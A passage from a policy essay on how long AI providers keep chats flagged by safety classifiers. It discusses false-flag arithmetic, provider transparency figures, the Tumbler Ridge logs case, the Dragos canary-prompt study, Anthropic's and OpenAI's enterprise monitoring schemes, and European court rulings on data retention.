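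Referrals have since risen sharply. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. In the third quarter of 2026, it referred more than 200, a rate of over 800 a year. More users and better detection may explain part of the increase, but the looser criteria are an obvious cause. OpenAI did not need to store data for longer to make more referrals.

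### Why most flags for rare crimes are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces more wrong flags than correct ones when it is used to detect something rare. The numbers in the following example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such classifier.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. A classifier flags 90 per cent of these 1,000 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which is 900 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who are not. Human reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. They confirm 90 per cent of the true flags and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the false ones.

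| Group | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 810 | About 5,000 | 14% |
| Dismissed by a reviewer | 90 | About 95,000 | 0.1% |
| Never flagged | 100 | About 99.9 million | 0.0001% |

Before human review, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The classifier wrongly flags only one innocent user in 1,000, but with about 100 million innocent users, that comes to 100,000 people. If it wrongly flagged a tenth as many, 900 of about 10,900 flags would be correct, so about eleven in twelve would still be wrong.

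Human review raises the share of correct flags from 0.9 to 14 per cent. But about six in seven of the people still flagged after review are not planning violence, so a provider that called them all confirmed threats would mislabel 5,000 people.

A flag is "wrong" here if the person flagged poses no danger. Some of those 5,000 may still have broken the provider's rules, for instance by sending an abusive message in anger. Flagging them can be correct under those rules and still be poor evidence that they will hurt anyone.

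### Storing flags that nobody has read

Suppose the classifier produces the same number of false flags every month. A provider that keeps each flagged conversation for 30 days would hold about 100,000 innocent ones at any time. Keeping them for two years would raise that to about 2.4 million without making the flags any more accurate.

The chance of finding one person who is planning a massacre is a reasonable argument for storing 111 other chats if someone reads them. It is a much weaker argument for keeping them unread, because storage alone doesn't identify the one person in 112 who is dangerous. A danger serious enough to justify keeping a conversation also justifies reading it soon.

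At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing all 100,900 flags in the example would take almost 17,000 hours of work each month, or roughly 120 full-time reviewers. Real providers may have far fewer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with disturbing messages. A backlog is a reason to keep unread flags a little longer, but it also gives a provider an incentive to store conversations instead of hiring reviewers.

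The example also gives a reason to keep flags that reviewers have dismissed, since a user with a dismissed flag is still far more likely to be dangerous than an average user. Of the roughly 95,000 dismissed users, 90 are planning violence, or about one in 1,050, compared with one in a million among people the classifier never flagged.

But to keep those 90 people's conversations, the provider would have to keep the conversations of 95,000 others, including Marta's. The 90 people's conversations would help only if the same people came to the provider's attention again and a reviewer read the earlier conversations. A brief note of each dismissal, with the date and category, would provide much of that benefit.

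The mathematical argument for keeping a first flag is that a second one can be very strong evidence. If the classifier's mistakes were completely independent of each other, it would flag again only about 100 of the 100,000 innocent people, along with 810 of the 900 who were planning violence. Nearly 90 per cent of the people with two flags would be planning violence.

Real mistakes aren't independent, because a novelist like Marta keeps returning to the same subject. If the classifier flagged exactly the same people each time, the second flag would add no information, and still only 0.9 per cent of flags would be right. The real share for repeat flags is somewhere between 0.9 and 90 per cent, and a provider can find it by checking how often reviewers dismiss them. Until then, it should not treat a user's second flag as confirmation of the first.

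Wrong flags are less of a concern for misuse that software can recognise directly. Hash-matching, for instance, compares files with known child sexual abuse material, so it doesn't depend on inferring what the user intends. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, and 12,614 of them came from hash-matching. A retention period that suits those records could be far too long for a conversation that a classifier flags as possibly violent.

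### What providers publish about their mistakes

An outsider would need to know how many flags a provider raises and how many its reviewers dismiss to replace the invented numbers with real ones. Anthropic comes closest to publishing this, because it reports its bans, appeals and reversals for each half-year. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for late 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
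|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have become less careful as it banned more people, it may have become more generous with appeals, or it may have banned people for different reasons. It does not break the figures down by reason, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

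As in 2025, few banned users appealed. If the rest would have succeeded at the same rate, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But some innocent people will have opened another account or given up instead of appealing.

These figures don't measure how many flags are wrong. Providers ban users after deciding that they broke a rule, and someone whose flag never led to a penalty has nothing to appeal. The figures therefore leave out both Marta and everyone whose flag nobody has read. They also come from a system that now bans about 63,000 accounts a day, so software probably decides most cases without a person reading the chats.

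OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page has totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, including 126,597 reports to the same clearing house in the first half of 2026. The page does not show how many accounts OpenAI banned, how many users appealed or how often its classifiers were wrong.

European law requires OpenAI and Anthropic to publish reports on content moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that human oversight supplements the company's automated tools and is meant to reduce mistakes. The overview in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers. Neither text includes an error rate. Both companies publish their detailed figures in separate spreadsheets, and Anthropic's cover only the parts of Claude that fall under the law.

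More information may follow in 2027. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting early that year, with data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to any particular measures. When it announced its 200 referrals, it did not say how many had led to arrests or charges, or how many users it had examined to find them. ChatGPT must also comply with the EU's strictest rules for large online services by January 2027, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

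Two figures would help most in deciding how long to keep flagged data. One is the share of flags that human reviewers dismiss in each category of misuse. The other is the number of cases in which a record more than 30 days old, which the provider would otherwise have deleted, changed a decision to ban or refer someone. A provider could publish both without revealing how its detection works.

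## Exposure of retained data, and ways to keep less of it

Even if a provider finds real attackers in its old records, it has to weigh that benefit against the risk to other users' records. The longer it keeps a flagged conversation, the more chances there are for someone to steal it or use it for another purpose. People who expect this may also stop telling chatbots certain things.

### Training on flagged chats

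Marta, the thriller writer, has turned off training in her settings. Anthropic's privacy policy would still let the company use her chat for safety research and to train its safety models, because a classifier flagged it.

This makes sense because a classifier trained on chats that reviewers have dismissed as false alarms may be less likely to flag similar harmless chats, such as a novelist's. But it also gives the provider a motive to keep those chats when it no longer needs them to check on anyone.

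The classifier itself poses little risk to Marta because it returns a score rather than text, so it is unlikely to repeat her words to a stranger, as a chatbot might. The bigger risk is the dataset, which staff may be able to read and may outlast the original chat. Besides removing her name, the provider could cut the passage about her antidepressant, or have a model invent a manuscript that sets off the classifier in the same way. Either version would probably teach the classifier nearly as much about fiction as the original would.

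Some business customers get better terms. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring scheme under which Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on businesses' conversations. The company evidently thinks it can build good classifiers without those conversations, although perhaps only because it can learn from consumers' chats.

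### Who wanted the Tumbler Ridge logs

After the attack in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, several parties tried to obtain the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI that same month for information about its policies and about "the specific interactions that its applications had" with the attacker, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its responses, and whether those responses could influence behaviour. The office exists to protect privacy, but it is demanding a user's private conversations because it can hardly judge how the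 company handled them without seeing them.

The provincial government also wanted the logs. On 21 September, Attorney General Niki Sharma said that OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). She was announcing that the province had sued the company in California, where victims and their families have also sued.

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the federal court in California to keep the logs sealed from public view. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal all of them and set 8 December for their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). American courts generally let the public see what the parties file, so OpenAI needed specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. The judge thought a request to seal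 everything was especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

OpenAI relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. The judge found none of these persuasive. OpenAI's reference to the privacy law was too vague, and nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

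The judge granted the plaintiffs' request for narrow redactions to conversations that gave practical advice on making explosives or other weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, which was part of ChatGPT's answer to someone who claimed to be a minor with mental-health problems. The lawsuits are largely about that answer. The most intimate parts of a chat can be the hardest to keep out of public view because they may be what the case is about.

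Most flagged chats will never reach a courtroom. In this case, the user and eight other people are dead, and public interest in what ChatGPT wrote is unusually strong. A living user could object to the release if she knew about it. But OpenAI had strong reason to resist, because its own reputation was at stake, and it still lost. A user whose chat matters less to the company can't count on a better defence.

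Suppose Marta's boss recognises himself in her novel and sues her for libel. His lawyers ask a court to order the provider to hand over everything she wrote about him. The provider has nothing to hand over if it deleted the chat soon after dismissing the flag. But if it kept the chat for two years, her boss could read her complaints about him and what she wrote about her medication. Police with a warrant could likewise obtain flagged chats from the past two years instead of the past few weeks.

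Early deletion can destroy evidence that people need in court. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for example, need the logs to argue that OpenAI was negligent, and a company with something to hide might welcome a rule that required it to delete them. Courts can partly address this with legal holds, which suspend deletion once a dispute is expected, but a hold cannot recover chats deleted before anyone knew they mattered.

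### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security company Dragos looked for theft at AI providers. Dragos sent the providers about two million prompts containing fake secrets and waited to see whether anybody used them. Each prompt had its own web link and keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so if someone tried to log in with one, the researchers could tell which prompt someone had read.

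KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes a test that ran from July to November 2026 and found attackers at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, attackers took every request the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. They obtained a couple of hundred keys and tried some of them within hours. Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers carried a zero-data-retention label.

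Dragos has not named the three companies. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, removed three providers after the report and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its model connections. Nobody has confirmed that the providers it removed are the same three companies.

The largest theft in this study doesn't support the argument that providers should keep less data. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, in which case even instant deletion would not have prevented the theft.

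It also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on six devices. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had read a stored copy.

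Security monitoring can also create such copies. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, admitted on 24 November that its monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that some of these requests carried the zero-retention label. Customers who had chosen zero retention would not have expected any of their data to be in a security log. MiniMax has since deleted the links from those logs, and it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached outsiders.

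The retention period matters most when a thief copies the archive, because the longer the provider keeps conversations, the more the thief gets. Someone who intercepts traffic for an hour gets only that hour's conversations, whatever the provider's rules. An archive of flagged chats would also save a blackmailer from searching through ordinary ones, because classifiers have already picked out and labelled the alarming conversations. Dragos did not test how often thieves reach such archives, so its study cannot be used to estimate this risk.

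### What people stop writing

Fear of a leak can also harm a user, even if no leak happens, by stopping her from asking a question. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the messages people decide not to send, so researchers have looked instead for sudden changes in people's behavior after news about surveillance.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by roughly a fifth after the press revealed in June 2013 that American intelligence agencies were monitoring the internet on a huge scale, and the longer-term trend also changed. Reading about terrorism in an encyclopaedia is legal, so many of the missing readers were probably people like Marta.

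The study is ten years old and concerns government surveillance rather than a company's records. It also cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effect of how long somebody keeps the record. A provider that already scans every message needs to know whether people would write more freely if it kept flagged chats for 30 days instead of two years. It could find out by randomly assigning users different retention periods, telling them which period applied to them, and comparing how often they raised subjects such as health.

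Businesses have reacted to a change in retention alone. In June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models. An anonymous adviser to companies, quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), said many had an "almost allergic reaction". But this is one person's impression, and many executives were worried about trade secrets rather than private thoughts. Businesses also have lawyers who read the terms. Most consumers probably don't know how long a provider keeps flagged chats, so a shorter period would reassure them only if they heard about it, and they are more likely to hear that a judge has ordered the release of someone's conversations.

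### Less data, or fewer readers

Both the proportionality test and the GDPR require a provider to consider less intrusive methods that would work about as well. This applies to how much data it stores and how many people can read it. A provider that needs to store a whole conversation may not need to let its staff open it.

| Method | What it protects | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the score, delete the text | Everything the user wrote | A way to check the score |
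| Store identity apart from content | The user's name, from reviewers | Some speed in an emergency |
| Store the text with the customer | The text, from the provider's staff | Evidence it can open by itself |
| Encrypt with the customer's keys | The text, from staff and from anyone who steals the files | Review without the customer's help |

**Keeping only the score** reduces exposure the most. If the provider deleted Marta's chat and kept only a label with a date, neither a thief nor her boss's lawyers could learn about her medication. The provider could still count repeated flags, but it could not review the chat again after its criteria changed, which is the most convincing reason to keep old records. For example, OpenAI could not have reconsidered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account if it had kept only scores.

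**Separating identity from content** keeps the text but makes it harder to connect with a person. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI asks developers who build on its models to send a stable, "privacy-preserving" code for each user with their requests. OpenAI can then see that the same person sent several worrying requests without necessarily knowing who it is, while the developer keeps the list of names. A chatbot company could similarly show reviewers its own users' flagged chats under a code, and let a second team look up the name only after the reviewers confirm a danger.

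That would not hide everyone. Marta's chat contains her boss's name and enough about her job for a colleague to recognise her. The separation also has to be reversible, because the provider must be able to find a user's name quickly if that user is about to hurt someone. Its main benefit is that a curious employee, or a thief who gets only one of the two databases, learns less.

**Customer-held storage** keeps the text on computers that the customer controls. With **customer-held keys**, the provider stores the text in encrypted form, and the customer holds the keys needed to decrypt it. In either case, a court could still order the customer to produce the text, but the provider would have nothing readable to hand over.

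Monitoring software needs access to the unencrypted conversation at some point, because it can't look for patterns in text it cannot read. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes technical ways to make this safer. One is confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a computer that even its operator cannot normally look into. Another is remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify which software is running there. Together they could let a customer check that only the agreed safety program had read its data, instead of relying on the provider's word. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, security incidents and appeals. An update could replace the program the customer had verified with one that copies everything.

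### Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about zero retention

In 2026 the two companies tried several of these methods on their business customers. Until that summer, both offered zero data retention to eligible businesses and checked each request separately.

Anthropic changed its rule on 9 June, when it designated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as models that needed extra safeguards. Customers had to accept 30 days of storage to use them. One attack Anthropic had in mind is sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through.

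Automated systems searched the stored text for patterns. Anthropic's staff could open a conversation only if the systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations in software that blocked copying and downloading. For customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, the data stayed in the customer's own cloud environment.

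Anthropic has described the exception to the 30-day limit in two ways. One version of its help page exempts anything its automated systems have flagged. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the affected models as of November, exempts only data that are part of a safety investigation or that the company must keep by law. Many flags are probably wrong, so the first wording could cover far more people than the second.

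The company knew that customers would dislike the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which the company acknowledged a real risk to its business but called storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI answered on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing. It agreed about the problem, and its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes to connect such conversations without letting OpenAI staff read them. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's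 keys. Automated systems compare related conversations. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity.

OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer. If the customer thinks the alert is wrong, it can check its own records and choose which parts to show OpenAI. The exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse still applies, so OpenAI's staff can review those images.

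Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords. The systems send flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Businesses can choose customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately.

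By late November the scheme was in public beta. Pogorelec reports that each alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect it from the company's storage and look up the conversation there. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data have reached the customer, and their staff cannot read the conversations. For some customers of Amazon and Google, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself, and the data never leave its systems.

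| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced by | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, September |
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or in the customer's cloud environment | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who investigates a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
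| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | Category and severity | No conversations |

Both newer schemes still expose conversations to the provider's machines. The model has to read a prompt to answer it, and the monitoring software has to read it again to compare it with others. The attackers whom Dragos caught copying requests on arrival would still have got them. Customers do benefit, because the provider keeps no readable archive that its employees could browse.

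The dispute also weakens the argument that a provider must hold its customers' text to protect the public. In August Anthropic called 30-day storage essential, but about three weeks later it offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. Anthropic could fairly reply that these are well-known businesses using Claude internally, that its other safeguards still screen their requests, and that it can withdraw the offer if someone abuses it. But these reasons support basing retention on risk, and that approach could apply to individuals too.

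It is unknown whether the new schemes catch as many attackers as the old rule, and neither company's announcement compares them. A regulator deciding whether customer-held storage is a real alternative would want that comparison, which only the companies can make.

### When the employer gets the alert

Suppose Marta works for a bank and asks her questions on the bank's Claude account during lunch. Under the June rule, Anthropic might have kept her chat for 30 days, and if its systems had flagged the chat, an Anthropic reviewer who had never met her might have read it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank keeps the chat. Its security team receives any alert and can read the full text, including her complaint about her boss and the name of her antidepressant.

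This gives the bank better privacy, because no outsider can read its data, but it could be much worse for Marta. A stranger at Anthropic could close the account, but her employer can dismiss her, as Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer did after reading his private messages. One of the people who approve access to the alerts might work under the boss she was complaining about.

The system mainly looks for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords, so it might not flag a violent scene in a thriller. But ordinary conversations are stored as well as flagged ones, so the bank could read Marta's chat without any alert. Many employers could already record what their staff type into a chatbot, so for them the system adds less new risk, but an employer that had never kept such records would now have a security reason to start.

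The criteria from Bărbulescu's case are about employers, so they fit this situation better than they fit an AI provider. To meet them, a bank could warn its staff, let only the security team see alerts, give managers no access to the text, and forbid anyone to use what they find for anything but security. Anthropic lets customers set their own access policies, so a bank can do all of this but doesn't have to. Anthropic names security, product, compliance and delivery teams among the people who advised it on the design, but not employees or their unions.

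Sending alerts only to the customer's own security team also creates a safety problem. If a criminal group sets up a company and becomes a customer, the alerts will go to the attackers. OpenAI's scheme handles this better in principle, because OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. Anthropic limits its scheme to eligible customers, which should exclude many such companies. An honest customer may also fail to stop misuse if nobody reads the alerts. Help Net Security points out that the customer now has to find people to handle the queue.

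### No such option for consumers

Neither scheme is available to someone with an ordinary account. Axios notes that users of OpenAI's free, Go, Plus and Pro plans keep their existing settings, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that zero retention never covered those plans. Anthropic's June rule did not affect consumers because the company already stored their chats. So consumers, who are the most likely to discuss their health or their marriage with a chatbot, have the fewest ways to stop the company from storing those conversations.

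This is partly unavoidable, because independent review of consumer chats requires somebody other than the user to hold the text, at least for a while. If Marta held her own flagged data, so would a man planning an attack, and he could delete the evidence as soon as an alert appeared. He also has no security team to investigate him.

But most of the protections in the June rule, such as the small group of reviewers, the block on copying and the access log, don't depend on who holds the text. A provider could apply them to every flagged consumer chat now, without asking the user to store anything. It could also lock a flagged chat after the first review and give the key to a separate team, which would release the key only for an appeal, a new flag or a legal demand. A court could still get the text, but far fewer employees would have access to it.

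A provider that objects to the expense would have to explain why a bank's spreadsheets deserve more care than a person's description of a mental breakdown. Banks pay more and can switch providers, but those commercial reasons would carry little weight in a test that balances the company's interests against the user's rights.

### Disputing a score without the text

Deleting the text also removes the best evidence in the user's favour. Suppose Marta's provider deletes her manuscript after two years but keeps its high score for planned violence five years longer. In the fourth year, the provider flags her again while she is writing a sequel. A reviewer sees the old score and wonders whether this is a pattern. Marta can explain that she writes thrillers, but neither she nor the reviewer can confirm that the first chat was part of one.

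An expert can check a disputed fingerprint by comparing the two prints again, but nobody can repeat the classifier's test once the original text is gone. By the fourth year, the provider will probably have replaced the classifier too, and the new one might have recognised the scene as fiction.

A business customer under OpenAI's scheme is in a stronger position because it has the text and can use it in an appeal. This helps the customer more than the individual user. If Marta used a writing app whose developer had this arrangement, the developer would hold her chat and decide whether to defend her, and it might find it cheaper to close her account.

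A provider could make a bare score fairer by storing a few more facts with it, such as the classifier's version, its error rate for that category, and whether a person read the chat and what they decided. None of this would reveal anything about Marta's life. Her flag would be marked "dismissed by a reviewer," so the reviewer in the fourth year would have an answer. If nobody had reviewed a flag, the record would at least show that it was an untested guess.

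Before deleting a flagged chat, the provider could also let the user download a copy with a digital signature, a code that lets the provider confirm later that nobody has altered the file. Only she would then hold the evidence. This works only if she knows about the flag. If the provider deletes her text without notifying her but keeps her score, it protects her privacy but leaves her without evidence she could use to defend herself.

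## How long flagged data may be kept

A provider that deletes a chat and its score together still has to choose when to delete them. No European court has set a retention period for chatbot conversations, but the European Court of Human Rights has ruled on retention periods for police records that ranged from five years to forever.

### Forty years for blows with an umbrella

In January 2008, a farmers' union rally in the French Basque Country ended in scuffles with gendarmes. A court gave Jean-Michel Aycaguer a suspended two-month prison sentence for hitting some of them with an umbrella. Another court later fined him 500 euros for refusing to give a DNA sample for the national database.

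In *Aycaguer v. France* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that France breached a convicted man's right to private life by punishing him for refusing to give a DNA sample, because the rules for the DNA database gave him too little protection. French law allowed storage for up to 40 years. The government was meant to set shorter periods for less serious offences but never did, so the judges treated the 40 years as "a norm rather than a maximum". The same period applied to his offence, striking at gendarmes with an umbrella, and to crimes against humanity. Convicted people, unlike suspects, could not ask for their data to be deleted.

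France has since changed both rules, according to the Council of Europe's *France reinforces the guarantees around the FNAEG national automated genetic fingerprints database*. In 2019, convicted people gained the right to request early deletion. Since 2021, retention periods have depended on the seriousness of the offence and on whether the person was an adult.

*Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020) concerned Fergus Gaughran, who pleaded guilty to drink-driving in Northern Ireland in 2008. He was fined £50 and lost his licence for a year. The police intended to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely, and could delete them only in exceptional circumstances. The government argued that the more data police keep, the more crime they prevent. The judges replied that this argument would justify storing data on the whole population. They also noted that, by the government's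 own account, convicted people were most likely to be convicted again within about two years.

Keeping Gaughran's photograph became more intrusive over time. Britain's Supreme Court had approved the storage in 2015 partly because nobody could search the local database by face. By the time the case reached the European Court of Human Rights, police could upload the picture to a national database with facial recognition. Keeping a stored conversation could likewise become more intrusive as AI models improve.

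The Court has also accepted very long periods. In *B.B. c. France* (2009), it upheld 30 years on a register of sex offenders for a man who had served a sentence for raping and sexually assaulting minors. Less serious offenders stayed on the register for 20 years. The man could ask a prosecutor to remove him earlier, once his conviction no longer had legal effects, and could challenge a refusal before two levels of judge. The Court said that such a long period might have been a problem without this chance to seek early removal.

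In *Peruzzo and Martens v. Germany* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights rejected two men's complaints about DNA profiling as manifestly ill-founded, even though German law set no maximum period for keeping the profiles. One man was a drug trafficker serving almost six years, and the other had convictions for stalking and for attacks with pepper or tear gas. German courts could order a DNA profile only after a serious offence or repeated offending, and had to explain why they expected further offences. The police then had to check at least every ten years whether they still needed an adult's profile.

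In *P.N. v. Germany* (2020), the Court considered the retention period closest to a provider's. A man had bought a stolen bicycle, but prosecutors dropped the case because they could not prove he knew it was stolen. The police still took his photograph, fingerprints and palm prints, because he had 13 convictions from 1986 to 2001 and a more recent one. They would normally delete the data after five years if he stayed out of trouble. The Court found no violation.

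| Case | Person | Data | Period | Chance of earlier deletion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aycaguer* | Convicted of a minor assault | DNA profile, which he refused to give | 40 years in practice | None for convicted people | Violation |
| *Gaughran* | Convicted of drink-driving | DNA profile, fingerprints, photograph | Indefinite | Only in exceptional circumstances | Violation |
| *B.B.* | Convicted of raping minors | Identity, address, conviction | 30 years | On request, with appeal to judges | No violation |
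| *Peruzzo and Martens* | Convicted of serious or repeated offences | DNA profile | No maximum | Check at least every ten years, or on request | Complaints rejected |
| *P.N.* | Repeat offender whose latest case was dropped | Photographs, fingerprints, palm prints, description | Normally five years | On request, with appeal to judges | No violation |

The Court has not applied a fixed time limit. It accepted 30 years for a rapist and no maximum for a drug trafficker, but rejected 40 years for a man convicted of striking at police with an umbrella. In *Gaughran*, it wrote that the length of storage "is not necessarily conclusive" for convicted people. It also considered whether the rules took account of how serious the offence was and whether the person had a real chance of getting the data deleted.

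A provider can't simply adopt the longer periods, because every person in the table had a conviction. The Court considered the risk of stigma lower for them than for S. and Marper, who had not been convicted. It distinguished *P.N.* from their case because the applicant had earlier convictions. Even then, it accepted that dropped cases could count only "to a very limited extent" in predicting future trouble.

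A Northern Irish judge defended indefinite storage in Gaughran's case by arguing that any time limit is somewhat arbitrary and that setting different limits for different offences creates work. Both points are true, but they don't show that police need the data forever. Lord Kerr, who dissented in the Supreme Court, found no evidence that anybody had considered whether it was necessary to keep everything from every convicted person indefinitely. A provider that keeps flagged data for two years without having considered whether one would be enough would have the same difficulty justifying the longer period.

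### Logging everyone, or only flagged users

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice ruled on a different kind of storage, in which companies keep records on everybody in case some prove useful. The court struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Each EU country could choose a retention period between six months and two years.

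The judges objected that this covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to serious crime. They also criticised the retention period because the directive did not distinguish between kinds of data by usefulness or require countries to base their choice of period on objective criteria.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the same court held that a country generally may not order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. It may do so for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. To fight serious crime, it may order companies to keep data on particular groups of people or places, chosen by objective criteria. The court also allowed some broader storage of internet addresses.

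Both rulings concern laws that force companies to store data, so they do not directly forbid OpenAI's 30-day log of API use or Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models. But those logs are general in the sense the judges meant, since they include people who have done nothing to attract attention. They also contain what people wrote, which the directive did not cover. A law requiring every AI company to keep such a log for the police would be hard to defend on ordinary crime-fighting grounds, even though 30 days is much shorter than six months.

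Storing only flagged chats is closer to targeted storage, because there is some reason to keep each record. That can justify a longer period, but only if the reason is good enough. A breach of a usage policy may have nothing to do with serious crime, and a classifier may be wrong. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the judges required a person to re-examine any match from automated analysis before the authorities took a measure against someone, because automated analysis makes mistakes, which is also true of classifiers.

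A provider could therefore keep its general log briefly, move flagged conversations to a separate store with its own limits, and delete the rest when the log's retention period ends. If it instead kept the whole log for two years because a few users might be dangerous, it would lose the main argument for flagging.

### Three years in Scotland

For people without convictions, the British statutes are a closer model than the judgments above. Scotland's three-year rule, which came up in *S. and Marper*, covers people prosecuted for a sexual or violent offence but not convicted. The rule is in *Part II Police Functions* of Scotland's Criminal Procedure Act of 1995. The three years run from the end of the case. In the last three months, the chief constable may ask a sheriff, a local judge, for an extension. Each extension can last up to two years, and either side can appeal.

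England and Wales adopted a similar system in 2012, after abandoning a 2010 plan. The *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 Explanatory Notes* (2012) compare the rules.

| Stage reached | 2010 plan | Scotland | 2012 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, minor offence, no conviction | 6 years | No storage | No storage |
| Adult arrested for a serious offence but not charged | 6 years | No storage | 3 years if a commissioner agrees, plus 2 if a court agrees |
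| Adult charged with a serious offence but not convicted | 6 years | 3 years, plus 2-year extensions by a court | 3 years, plus one 2-year extension by a court |
| Under 18, charged with a serious offence but not convicted | 3 years | Same as for adults | Same as for adults |
| Under 18, first conviction for a minor offence | 5 years | Indefinite | 5 years, plus the length of any custodial sentence |
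| Adult convicted of any recordable offence | Indefinite | Indefinite | Indefinite |

Under the 2012 Act, the police need more approval to keep a profile when the evidence against someone is weaker. They can keep the profile of a person charged with a serious offence for three years without permission. If they only arrested the person, they need permission from an independent commissioner. If the offence was minor, they must delete the profile.

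Even then, police may search the database once before destroying the profile. A provider could similarly compare a newly flagged account with its records of banned users, act on any match, and then delete the flag if a reviewer dismisses it. This would let the provider use the data once without keeping them.

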